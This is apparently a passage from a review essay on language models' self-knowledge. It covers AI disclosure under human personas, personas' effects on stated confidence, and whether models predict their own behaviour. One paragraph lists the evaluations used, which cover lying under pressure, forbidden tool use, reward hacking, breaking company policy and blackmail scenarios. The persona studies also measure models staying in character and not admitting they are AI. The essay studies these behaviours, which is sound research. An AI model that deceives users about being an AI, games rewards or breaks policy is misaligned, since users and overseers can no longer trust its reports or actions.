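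The 27.4% is therefore the share of neurosurgeon replies that acknowledged being an AI, not the share that described the model's limits accurately. The judge's instructions classified a remark like "I only know what I know" as human. Diep treats every reply without disclosure as a fabrication, which is too strong for replies like that. The judge also wasn't given the earlier turns, so a model that had disclosed in its second answer and then listed its limits without mentioning AI again was counted as staying in character.

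### Differences between models and professions

Few models were close to the 24% average for the neurosurgeon persona. When Diep ran this persona a second time, six models disclosed that they were AI in 44% to 66% of replies, and the other ten did so in 13% or less. Across all four professions, disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

Larger models did not reliably disclose more often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, disclosed in 61% of replies, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did so in 4%. The rank correlation between size and disclosure was 0.26, which is not statistically significant, though sixteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Diep also reports that a model's identity predicts disclosure far better than its size does. That comparison heavily favours identity, because a model's identity also determines its size.

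In two pairs of related models, the one trained for extended reasoning disclosed much less often. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B disclosed in 24% of replies and the ordinary version in 73%, while DeepSeek-R1 disclosed in 18% and DeepSeek-V3 in 74%. But GPT-OSS-20B, also a reasoning model, disclosed in 71%. The models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their later training, so the cause is unclear.

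All sixteen models disclosed that they were AI more often as a financial advisor than as a neurosurgeon, by 10 to 68 percentage points. Diep suggests that models learned openness from the regulatory disclaimers common in financial writing but did not extend it to medicine. Only 2% of the financial advisor's replies contained gendered words such as "he" or "mother", compared with 11% to 20% under the other personas. This might point to special training for financial topics, but it might also follow from the disclosures themselves, since a model that presents itself as software has less reason to mention relatives.

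The biographies in the prompts could also explain the difference. Software could have helped hundreds of clients with investment planning, as the financial advisor has, but only a human could have had the neurosurgeon's career or gone on the musician's international tours. Testing a financial advisor with 25 years at a leading bank and a medical adviser who has helped hundreds of patients would show whether the profession or the biography matters more.

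### Four versions of the neurosurgeon prompt

A model might stay in character because the persona makes it unable to report what it is, or because the persona discourages it from doing so even though it still can. To find out which, Diep changed one phrase at a time in the neurosurgeon prompt and repeated the four questions, collecting 3,200 replies for each version.

| Version | Added wording | Replies that disclose |
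|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 23.7% |
| Role-play | "You are roleplaying as" | 13.7% |
| General honesty | "Always prioritize honesty" | 28.3% |
| Permission | "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 65.8% |

Adding one sentence of permission nearly tripled the rate, but the effect differed greatly between models. Mistral Small rose from 0.5% to 90%, and phi-4 from about 50% to nearly 100%. Twelve of the sixteen models ended between roughly 69% and 100%. The other four (both Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout) stayed at 14% or below, and Llama 4 Scout fell from 13% to 5%.

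Models also responded very differently to the honesty instruction, even though its average effect was small. Disclosure rose by 44 points in the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and by 21 in DeepSeek-R1, but fell by 14 points in Phi-4 and by 12 in Llama 4 Scout. The role-play wording lowered disclosure mainly in models that already disclosed often, such as Phi-4, which went from about 50% to 10%. Most of the others disclosed too rarely for their rates to fall much.

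### A suppressed default or plain obedience

Diep concludes that models learn in training to admit to being an AI by default, and that the persona suppresses this default. When a prompt assigns a profession without mentioning disclosure, the two conflict and most models follow the persona, but the default returns if the prompt permits disclosure.

A simpler explanation is that models follow their prompts, acting as a surgeon when the prompt describes one and discussing their nature when instructed to. Diep raises this objection and gives four reasons to doubt it, some stronger than others.

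The best argument against the simpler account is that models almost always disclose that they are AI when the system prompt is empty. This shows that disclosure is the default, but someone who favours the simpler account can accept that and add that a later instruction overrides it.

Diep also points out that permission brought disclosure back only to 65.8%, well below the 99.8% under an empty prompt, as if the persona still influenced the models. But this average combines twelve models that mostly disclosed with four that rarely did. The permission also applies only if someone asks about the model's "true nature", and a question about how it acquired its expertise doesn't clearly qualify. A model could therefore stay in character while following the instruction exactly.

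The third reason is that "Always prioritize honesty" had only a weak effect, when a model that simply obeyed should have responded to it. But the instruction comes right after a sentence telling the model that it is a neurosurgeon, and an honest neurosurgeon would describe going to medical school. The permission sentence also hints, through the words "true nature", that the character is not the whole truth.

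Finally, Diep interprets the effect of the role-play wording as a sign that the persona's framing changes how prominent the default is. We would also expect the same fall if the model were obeying the prompt, since an instruction to play a part is a reason to stay in it. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini readily gave up a pretended identity, but only after someone told it that it could stop role-playing. None of the four questions here tells the model that.

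The experiment doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, but under both, the persona changes what the model says about itself without removing its knowledge of what it is. The twelve models that responded to permission provide direct evidence of this. Even Gemma 3 4B, which almost never disclosed being an AI as a neurosurgeon, did so in more than two thirds of its replies as a financial advisor. Diep tested the four wordings only on the neurosurgeon persona, didn't include closed commercial models, and never asked for a numerical confidence.

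### A character's limits and the model's own

A persona also has limits that differ from the model's. Shakespeare could not have known what a smartphone is, but a model playing him knows. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise such limits and whether they then keep to them. The benchmark has 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions, and the tests present historical characters with things they could not have come across.

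In the first test, the model plays Shakespeare and answers yes-or-no questions such as "Do you know Beth Harmon?" (Harmon is the chess prodigy in a modern television drama). The right answer is always no. In the second test, the model plays Shakespeare in a separate conversation and gets a multiple-choice question about who taught Harmon to play chess. The right choice is "I cannot answer that question".

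| Model | Denies knowing | Declines the question | Denies knowing but answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 38% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88% | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 60% | 25% |

Most of the models recognised the character's limits but often ignored them. The first column may overstate how well they recognised those limits, because a model that habitually answers no would score well without considering the character. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which often identified an impossible task without handling it correctly.

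The two commercial models from 2026 made nearly all their errors on real and fictional people from after the character's time. GPT-5.5 denied knowing them but answered anyway in 88% of cases, compared with 5% for modern objects and ideas. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 56% and 7%. Differences in how the questions are worded may explain some of the gap. A question about an object can ask what "you" do when your smartphone battery dies, which draws attention to the character, while the question about Beth Harmon reads like ordinary trivia. The prompt is also ambiguous, since it asks for both the correct answer and the answer the character would most likely give.

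Han and colleagues argue that models fail to hold back facts they have learned. To test this, they took the cases where a model had denied knowing someone but then picked the true fact about that person. They then asked for the same fact while the model played that person. Five of the six models got between 78% and 100% of these right, and Qwen3-8B got 50%. With no role, the six models answered between 64% and 99.5% correctly, where guessing would give 20%.

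This explanation fits GPT-5.5 and Gemini well but accounts for little of what GPT-4o did. In about 570 of 732 cases, GPT-4o denied knowing the person and then answered, picking the true fact in only 60 of those cases and a wrong answer in the rest. It may have been guessing as a Shakespeare who didn't know the person might, which is a different failure from revealing its own knowledge.

When both questions appeared in one conversation and GPT-4o had just denied knowing the person, it declined the factual question in 80.6% of cases, up from 10.4%. Han and colleagues caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer. Even so, the result resembles the effect of the permission sentence, because in both cases information the model already had began to affect its answers once the text mentioned it.

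A persona's claim not to know something is therefore poor evidence about the model. It may describe the character accurately without predicting what the model will answer next.

### Personas in long conversations

Diep's conversations ended after four questions, but a persona can weaken over a longer exchange. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire, a sitcom manager and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of 102 rounds. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or made everyday requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

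The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and asked the same test questions at each point. This let them measure the effect of conversation length without generating a new conversation for every question. A judge model also rated each reply in the conversations on knowledge of the character's background, style, and staying in character, which includes not mentioning being a language model.

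All three ratings fell as the conversations went on. With everyday requests, the drop was significant by the seventh round and never reversed. In interviews, it became significant only in the last rounds. Even the longest conversations fit within each model's context window, so exceeding it did not cause the drop.

As the persona faded, the models' answers became more like those they give with no persona. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved toward those of the plain model. Word patterns distinctive of the persona became rarer, while those typical of the plain model, such as "As an AI", became more common. By the end, the number of patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%. After 102 interview rounds, one model playing the vampire answered a question about crack cocaine by calling itself "a safe and helpful AI assistant".

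The prompt told the model not to reveal that it was an AI, even if the user asked directly, whereas the neurosurgeon prompt left the matter open. The model still returned to its usual self-description, which gives some support to the idea that this description is a trained default. The everyday requests may have hastened the return, because they included questions like "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", and one answer out of character stays in the conversation and can influence later ones. Larger models kept up their personas better, but even the largest lost some of the character.

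This fading means that what a model reports about itself depends on when someone asks. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, similarly notes that both the prompt and the model's prior tendencies shape an agent's self-description before any memory of past conversations does. But fading probably doesn't explain why the neurosurgeon's disclosures rose from 3% to 39% over four questions. Those conversations resembled the interviews, in which personas held up for most of the 102 rounds, so the content of the later questions is the more likely cause. Diep always asked the questions in the same order, and shuffling them would show whether their content or the fading caused the rise.

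## How personas change stated confidence and accuracy

A persona can change a model's calibration by changing its stated confidence, its accuracy or both. A new prompt changes the signed bias by

$$\Delta\mathrm{Bias}=\Delta\bar p-\Delta\bar y$$

where *p̄* is the average confidence and *ȳ* the success rate. If confidence and accuracy both fall by 15 points, the bias stays the same, and a researcher who looked only at the bias would conclude that the persona had no effect.

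In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that personas changed confidence but barely changed accuracy. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that giving models different personalities changed both. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) and *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy but not confidence. Nearly all the models in these four studies date from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the results may not hold for current models.

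### Predicting an expert's or a layperson's score

Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test written by people who have or are pursuing a PhD. Each model answered ten questions at a time and, in response to a separate prompt, estimated how many of the ten it could get right.

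The researchers then repeated the test with three roles: an expert in the subject, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. To compare the estimates for a role with the model's estimates for itself, they calculated

$$\text{Overplacement}=(C_{\text{role}}-A_{\text{role}})-(C_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{self}})$$

where *C* is the share of questions that the model expects to be right and *A* is the share that are. In psychology, overplacement usually means ranking oneself too high compared with others. The sign here works the other way, and a positive score means that the model overestimates the role more than it overestimates itself.

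Suppose a model gets 5 out of 10 both as itself and as an expert, but predicts 6 for itself and 9 for the expert. Its score is (0.9 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.5), or +0.3. Because accuracy is the same, the *A* terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the two predictions.

All three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layperson. For the randomly chosen person, Llama and GPT-4o also had negative scores, while Claude's estimates were fairly balanced. Accuracy stayed about the same in every role, so the scores mostly reflect what the models predicted.

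However, the prompts in the paper's appendix show that each model answered the questions as the persona but predicted a third person's score rather than its own. To answer the questions, the model received a prompt such as "You are a layman". To estimate the score, it read that someone called A was a layman in the subject, and had to consider A's ability and say how many questions A could answer.

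A low estimate for A is sensible, since most laypeople would do badly on expert-level physics. It was too low only because the "layperson" taking the test was a language model that still had its usual knowledge. The experiment shows that models give higher estimates for experts than for laypeople, and that playing a layperson reduced their accuracy only slightly. It doesn't show that speaking as an expert makes a model more confident in its own answers.

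Even smaller changes to the confidence question can affect the result. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared rewording the prompt that asks for an answer with rewording the prompt that asks for confidence. On a measure where higher values mean steadier confidence, the averages were 0.986 for the answer prompt and 0.913 for the confidence prompt. Researchers who vary a persona should therefore keep the confidence question the same. Xu and colleagues instead changed the question's subject from "you" to "A" when they changed the role.

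### Roles defined by race, gender and age

Xu and colleagues kept the question in the second person when they tested demographic roles. They told the model that it was, for example, a Hispanic woman aged 25–39, then asked it either to answer ten questions or to estimate how many "you" could answer. The roles covered four races, three genders and four age groups.

Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores in every demographic group. Both were less confident as women than as men or non-binary people, and less confident in the youngest and oldest age groups than in the two middle ones. GPT-4o's estimates were closer to its scores and varied little. Accuracy again barely changed, so the personas mainly affected the models' estimates.

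This is better evidence that a persona can change a model's estimate of its own score than the expert and layperson results are. A model's assigned age carries no information about how well it can answer chemistry questions, so a model that relied only on knowledge of its own ability would have ignored it. The effect of race is unclear because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its results show Llama underestimating its score most in that role.

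A human persona does not always produce underconfidence. In the appendix, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B gave higher estimates relative to their accuracy than the Llama models did in every demographic category.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

The estimates in these experiments came from a method that Xu and colleagues call answer-free confidence estimation. The model reads ten questions and estimates, from 0 to 10, how many it can answer. It answers them only in a separate prompt, so it makes the estimate without seeing its answers.

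The researchers compared this with other methods that use no persona. In the ordinary method, the model answers a question and states its confidence in the same reply. In the quiz method, it answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Model | Ordinary method | Quiz method | Estimate without answers |
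|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

These averages come from the paper's nine results for each model, because its column of averages appears to swap Claude's and GPT-4o's figures. Compared with the ordinary method, the reduction was 58% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o, but the paper reports the 58% figure for GPT-4o.

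The quiz method is a better comparison than the ordinary method for testing the effect of leaving out the answers, because the quiz and answer-free methods both use one estimate per ten questions, while the ordinary method uses one per question. Compared with the quiz method, leaving out the answers reduced ECE by more than half for Claude, but only from 0.18 to 0.13 for GPT-4o.

The improvement came mostly from hard questions. On expert chemistry, ECE fell from about 0.5 with the ordinary method to about 0.2 in all three models. On college biology, where the models got between 87% and 96% of answers right, ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17 for Llama and from 0.04 to 0.17 for Claude, and stayed at 0.04 for GPT-4o.

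A general drop in confidence would produce this pattern, because it corrects overconfidence on hard questions and creates underconfidence on easy ones. GPT-4o's estimates also followed its accuracy more closely as difficulty varied between sets of questions. Llama's and Claude's estimates stayed fairly flat, as if each model gave its usual level of confidence regardless of the questions.

Results for other models on expert physics are also consistent with a drop in confidence. Gemma 2 9B got 34.4% right with either method, but its average confidence fell from 99% with the ordinary method to 72% without answers. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 90B and Mixtral 8x7B also became less confident. All four models remained overconfident by at least 19 percentage points.

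On 100 questions from SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers, GPT-4o went from overconfident in the quiz to underconfident without answers in view. Its average confidence fell from 78% to 25%, while its accuracy was 36% both times. The paper gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 for the second result, which cannot be correct if the other figures are. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.11.

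Because the model gives one estimate for every ten questions, the method can't test whether it knows which of the ten it will get wrong. The method also yields few data points, since each combination of subject and level had between 100 and 340 questions and therefore 10 to 34 estimates. Changing the order of the questions or reducing the group size to five made little difference for GPT-4o.

Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the model's reply, so the model falls back on a typical confidence figure, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found is another possible explanation, because a model that hasn't answered yet has no answer of its own to favour.

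Asking a model for its confidence before it starts does not reliably prevent overconfidence on longer tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' programming experiments, Gemini 3 Pro was even more overconfident before the attempt than after it. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question in a single step, but it can't foresee every mistake it will make in a long piece of code, which may be why the benefit doesn't carry over.

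### Personality prompts in relevance judgments

To test a search engine, researchers need to know which passages are relevant to which queries. Chen and colleagues had five models rate relevance from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and compared the ratings with human labels. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

Each model did the task under eleven conditions. Ten used a prompt for a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A language model wrote these prompts from lists of keywords for each trait. The eleventh, the default, had no personality prompt, but it still included a persona in one of the two versions of the task, where the instructions began by describing the model as an expert in evaluating relevance.

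After each judgment, the model received the personality prompt again, together with the score it had given, and stated its confidence in that score from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a judgment as right if it matched the human label exactly. If *a* is the average confidence in right judgments and *b* the average confidence in wrong ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1, their three measures come to

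$$R_U=a,\qquad R_O=1-b,\qquad \mathrm{HMR}=\frac{2R_OR_U}{R_O+R_U}$$

*R_U* is higher when the model is confident in its correct answers, *R_O* is higher when it doubts its wrong ones, and HMR is an average of the two that is low if either one is low.

The high-neuroticism prompt reduced overconfidence in wrong judgments and improved HMR in every model except DeepSeek-V3, but it also made the models less confident when they were right. The low-conscientiousness prompt had the most consistent effect. It improved both *R_O* and HMR over the default in all 24 combinations of model, document collection and task version, although it also lowered the models' confidence when they were right.

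GPT-4o and both Llama models were most confident in their right judgments under the high-conscientiousness prompt, but they were also too confident in their wrong ones. High extraversion clearly caused overconfidence only in Llama 3 70B, although psychologists associate the two in people.

The personalities also changed the judgments themselves. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Prompting for low agreeableness, meaning scepticism and blunt criticism, improved kappa for every model on every collection. On one collection, DeepSeek-V3's kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308. The researchers suggest that assistant training makes models too generous and that a disagreeable persona makes them stricter. They leave open whether the human labellers simply judged in a similar way.

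High neuroticism also raised agreement in some models. Llama 3 8B's kappa rose from 0.064 to 0.139 on one collection when the model judged without step-by-step reasoning, although both values are low. A persona can therefore change which judgments are wrong as well as how confident the model is in them. *R_O* averages over only the wrong judgments, so it could rise because the persona corrected some confident mistakes, even if the model's confidence in every other judgment stayed the same.

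### Names, favourite colours and expert roles

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested much simpler personas, each with a single attribute, such as "You are an expert in math" or "Your favorite color is green". They gave nine openly available models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They had reviewed 21 earlier papers and found weak evidence that personas help. Fifteen of those papers tested only OpenAI models, and some did not test models without a persona for comparison.

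Some expert personas matched the whole task, while others matched the individual question at one of three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. Depending on the model and the type of expert, these personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B improved significantly on 37% of tasks when playing an expert in the question's specific field. The most specialised experts lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on 22% of tasks and raised it on half as many.

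Irrelevant details did more damage. The researchers gave the models one of twelve names or six favourite colours, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Their measure takes the lowest score among the twelve names or six colours and compares it with the score without a persona:

$$\text{Robustness}=\min_{p}\bigl(\text{accuracy with persona }p-\text{accuracy without a persona}\bigr)$$

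Even if names had no effect, the lowest of twelve scores would tend to fall below the baseline by chance. There are 4,374 comparisons across nine models, 27 tasks and eighteen names and colours, so a drop of 30 points is extreme rather than typical. But a separate analysis of all the personas, instead of only the worst, also found a significant drop in accuracy from irrelevant details, and larger models were no more robust.

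Accuracy did rise somewhat with the persona's supposed ability. Each step up in education, from "uneducated" through primary school to graduate level, added 0.7 percentage points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole scale. Each step closer to the task's subject added 0.2 points, and each step in specialisation added 0.8. Lower confidence under an uneducated persona may therefore be partly justified, but accuracy differences this small would justify only a small drop.

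The researchers tried to correct the unwanted effects by telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or by having them first answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. Both methods made Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B more robust but tended to harm the smaller models.

Liu and colleagues found that broader personality prompts can also lower accuracy. They told three small models to base decisions on either logic and consistency or empathy and personal values. These two preferences correspond to the Thinking and Feeling types of the Myers–Briggs personality test. They also told the models to apply the preference silently and keep to the required format.

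| Model | Science questions: logic prompt | Science questions: empathy prompt | Reading questions: logic prompt | Reading questions: empathy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.70 | −5.65 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.95 | −2.00 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.85 | −1.35 | −4.05 | −3.85 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on 2,000 easy science questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions about short passages. All the science scores fell, whether the prompt asked for logic or for empathy. Telling a model to be logical should not make it worse at science, so the content of the personality probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

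Training the models toward the same preferences, without a personality prompt, had less effect, changing accuracy on the science questions by no more than 0.85 points in any model. Some of the harm may therefore come from adding an instruction unrelated to the task. Some may also come from the format of the replies, because a reply counted as wrong if the software couldn't extract an answer from it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also extracted answers automatically.

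The trained preferences did change how readily models committed to an interpretation. One task asked whether an indirect reply to a question meant yes, no, a conditional yes or something unclear. The ordinary Llama 3.2 3B chose "unclear" for 23.9% of replies. The version trained toward empathy chose it for 72.4%, and the version trained toward logic for 2.7%. Across all four trained models, the logic versions scored better on this task. So a model can express far more uncertainty without getting better at identifying which replies are unclear.

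### Why a cautious persona can improve calibration

The high-neuroticism prompt describes an anxious person and tells the model to mention its "fears or doubts" and make self-critical remarks. A model that follows this instruction will state lower confidence whether or not it can detect its own mistakes. Since most models are overconfident, lowering stated confidence tends to improve calibration by itself, as in the earlier worked example of a uniform shift.

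HMR rewards such a shift especially strongly. If a model states the same confidence *c* for every judgment, then *a* and *b* both equal *c*, and

$$\mathrm{HMR}=2c(1-c)$$

A model that always states 90% scores 0.18. If a persona makes it state 50% every time, its score rises to 0.50, although its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right judgments from wrong ones. The score also doesn't depend on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% is perfectly calibrated on average but scores only about 0.10.

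HMR can rise while discrimination gets worse. Suppose a model averages 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong under the default prompt, and an anxious persona lowers these to 60% and 55%.

| Invented case | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 0.26 |
| Anxious persona | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.51 |

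The persona has doubled HMR but halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong judgments. That difference, *a* − *b*, equals *R_O* + *R_U* − 1 and would be a simple check on whether a personality helps a model recognise its errors. Chen and colleagues compare personalities by HMR instead, so the improvement in HMR under high neuroticism doesn't establish better self-knowledge.

The low-conscientiousness result is harder to attribute to an instruction. The prompt asks for a relaxed tone, little planning and occasional admissions of procrastination, but it doesn't ask the model to doubt its judgments. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing a less disciplined person has less need to defend the authority of its answers. The model may also have learned that careless people are often wrong and lowered its stated confidence to match the character, just as Xu and colleagues'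 models gave lower confidence for a layperson's answers. In either case, the model could state lower confidence without checking its judgments more closely.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the confidence figures are informative. They trained a conventional statistical classifier to predict the human labels from the relevance scores and confidence figures of all eleven conditions. The classifier learned from 10% of the labels in a new collection and predicted the rest. For GPT-4o mini without step-by-step instructions, kappa was 0.364 with the confidence figures and 0.321 without them. The best single personality reached 0.311.

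Removing the confidence figures also reduced agreement for Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3. But this test removed the default condition's confidence along with that of the ten personalities, so the default figure might have supplied most of the benefit. The experiment doesn't include a classifier that uses that figure alone. Even if the personalities did contribute, the classifier needed labelled examples to learn how to combine their answers, and no single persona gave the model that information.

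The irrelevant details that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested would be a good way to study this question. A favourite colour can lower a model's accuracy, but it implies nothing about ability, so the model has no stereotype to guide its confidence. If the model became less confident only on the questions that the colour had caused it to miss, it would have to be using some information about its own performance. An anxious persona can't test this as cleanly because its description already prompts the model to sound unsure.

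## Asking a model about itself or about AI systems in general

Blandfort and Pawar asked each model about the same situation twice, changing only the subject of the question from "you" to capable AI agents in general. They did this to separate a model's knowledge of itself from a general idea of how AI systems behave. If a model has knowledge of itself in particular, its answers about "you" should fit its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

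The study does not vary how a system prompt describes the model, so it tests the effect of an identity description only indirectly.

### One evaluation, step by step

The sycophancy evaluation, for example, uses 20 multiple-choice questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The model answers a question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The measured sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

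The simplest way to get a prediction is to describe this situation to the model for one subject and ask how often it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject. A more informative way is to show the model each question with the user's objection and ask what it would do. The average of these predictions is its predicted rate for the subject.

Blandfort and Pawar then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across subjects. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A constant prediction such as Llama's scores 0. Llama's item-by-item predictions reached +0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave in, which required no answer from Llama, reached +0.37.

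Even perfect self-knowledge would not produce a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are themselves uncertain. If a model got 16 questions right in a subject and would abandon 30% of such answers in the long run, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about 11 percentage points. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to find the reliability *R*, the correlation between one set of measured rates and another. The highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect, called the noise ceiling, is

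$$c=\sqrt{R}$$

They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. They used 34 of the subjects to choose the prompt wording and kept the other 23 for a single final test. Before that test, they wrote down thirteen predictions. Nine held, one held in part and three failed.

The other evaluations cover accuracy on the same MMLU questions, demographic bias, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and reward hacking, where the model picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points. Two more test whether an airline booking agent breaks company policy or passes the customer to a human, and the last uses scenarios such as blackmail. The twelve model entries are six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are each entered twice, with and without reasoning.

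### "You" against capable AI agents

The table gives the average correlations on the final test. The last two rows don't use any answers from the model whose behaviour is being predicted.

| Basis of the prediction | Sycophancy | Accuracy by subject | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, question about "you" | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Description, question about AI agents | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
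| Exact test items, question about "you" | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, question about AI agents | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, exact test items | +0.43 | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | +0.67 | +0.83 | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped considerably, but asking about "you" instead of AI agents did not. Over all nine evaluations, the question about AI agents did slightly better (+0.28) than the question about "you" (+0.24). The 95% interval for the difference ("you" minus AI agents) is −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage of asking about "you" is probably small.

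The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of +0.35. Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, which cancels some of the errors in individual answers. When models' answers were used one model at a time, they correlated at +0.27 with the same model's behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so another model's answers were about as good a predictor as the model's own.

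A record of a model's past behaviour helped the model no more than it helped an outsider predict the model's behaviour. When the prompt included a model's measured rates on some conditions, the model scored +0.19 at predicting its rates on the others. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, scored +0.28.

The question about AI agents may be a flawed control, because a model that reads a test item may work out its own response and then report it as what any capable agent would do. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without the word "you", and the two questions still performed equally well. However, the test item itself has to stay the same, so the model could still have been using its own response. The comparison of +0.27 with +0.25 is less vulnerable to this problem, because answers based on a model's own responses should fit its own behaviour best.

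Another test looked for self-knowledge in the difference between the two answers. Suppose a model abandons 40% of its correct answers in law, where other models abandon 25%. If it knows this about itself, it should give a higher figure for "you" than for AI agents in law, and a lower one in subjects where it is unusually firm. Write *sᵢ* for its prediction about itself in condition *i*, *gᵢ* for its prediction about AI agents, *yᵢ* for its measured rate and *ȳᵢ* for the average rate of the other models. Self-knowledge would make this correlation positive:

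$$\operatorname{corr}\bigl(s_i-g_i,\;y_i-\bar y_i\bigr)$$

In four versions of the test, the result lay between −0.03 and +0.05, and every interval included zero.

One analysis is consistent with some self-knowledge. After the researchers controlled for the other models' measured rates, item-by-item predictions about "you" still correlated with behaviour at +0.12 overall and +0.21 for sycophancy. But the sycophancy result was not among the planned tests, and a model could produce these correlations without self-knowledge by reading the items more closely than the other models do on average.

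The leading models did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allow the comparison, their predictions from a description were better by 0.02, but the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a real improvement.

### Accuracy by subject

The evaluation of accuracy comes closest to asking what a model knows about its own abilities. It gave nearly the same result for "you" (+0.43) as for AI agents (+0.40), but this says little about self-knowledge, because there was almost nothing specific to each model to know. Subjects that are hard for one model tend to be hard for all of them, and the other models' average accuracy alone predicted a model's accuracy at +0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that belongs to one model as

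$$\text{share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r*ₚₒₒₗ is the correlation with the other models' average and *c* is the noise ceiling. For accuracy, the ratio is about 0.98 and the share about 4%. A model with perfect knowledge of its peculiar strengths would hardly stand out on this evaluation. On the airline policy evaluation the share is about 97%, so failure there is more informative, although the test had only seven conditions and the model saw only the opening of each long interaction.

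Accuracy also depends on more than the model's behaviour. A model may correctly predict which option it will choose but not whether that option is right.

Correlation doesn't measure whether these predictions were too high or too low on average. When models had only a description, they underestimated their accuracy by 8 percentage points. When they saw the questions, they overestimated it by 7 points, in line with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found on programming tasks. But they also overestimated the accuracy of AI agents by 5 points on the same questions, measured against the same results, so most of this overconfidence isn't specific to statements about oneself. It may come from underestimating how hard the questions are.

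In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) worked around the problem of shared difficulty. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations, before it answered, whether its answer would be correct. They trained other classifiers to predict the same thing from a different model's activations on the same question. If a model's activations contain private information about whether it will answer correctly, the classifiers trained on them should predict better than those trained on the other model's activations.

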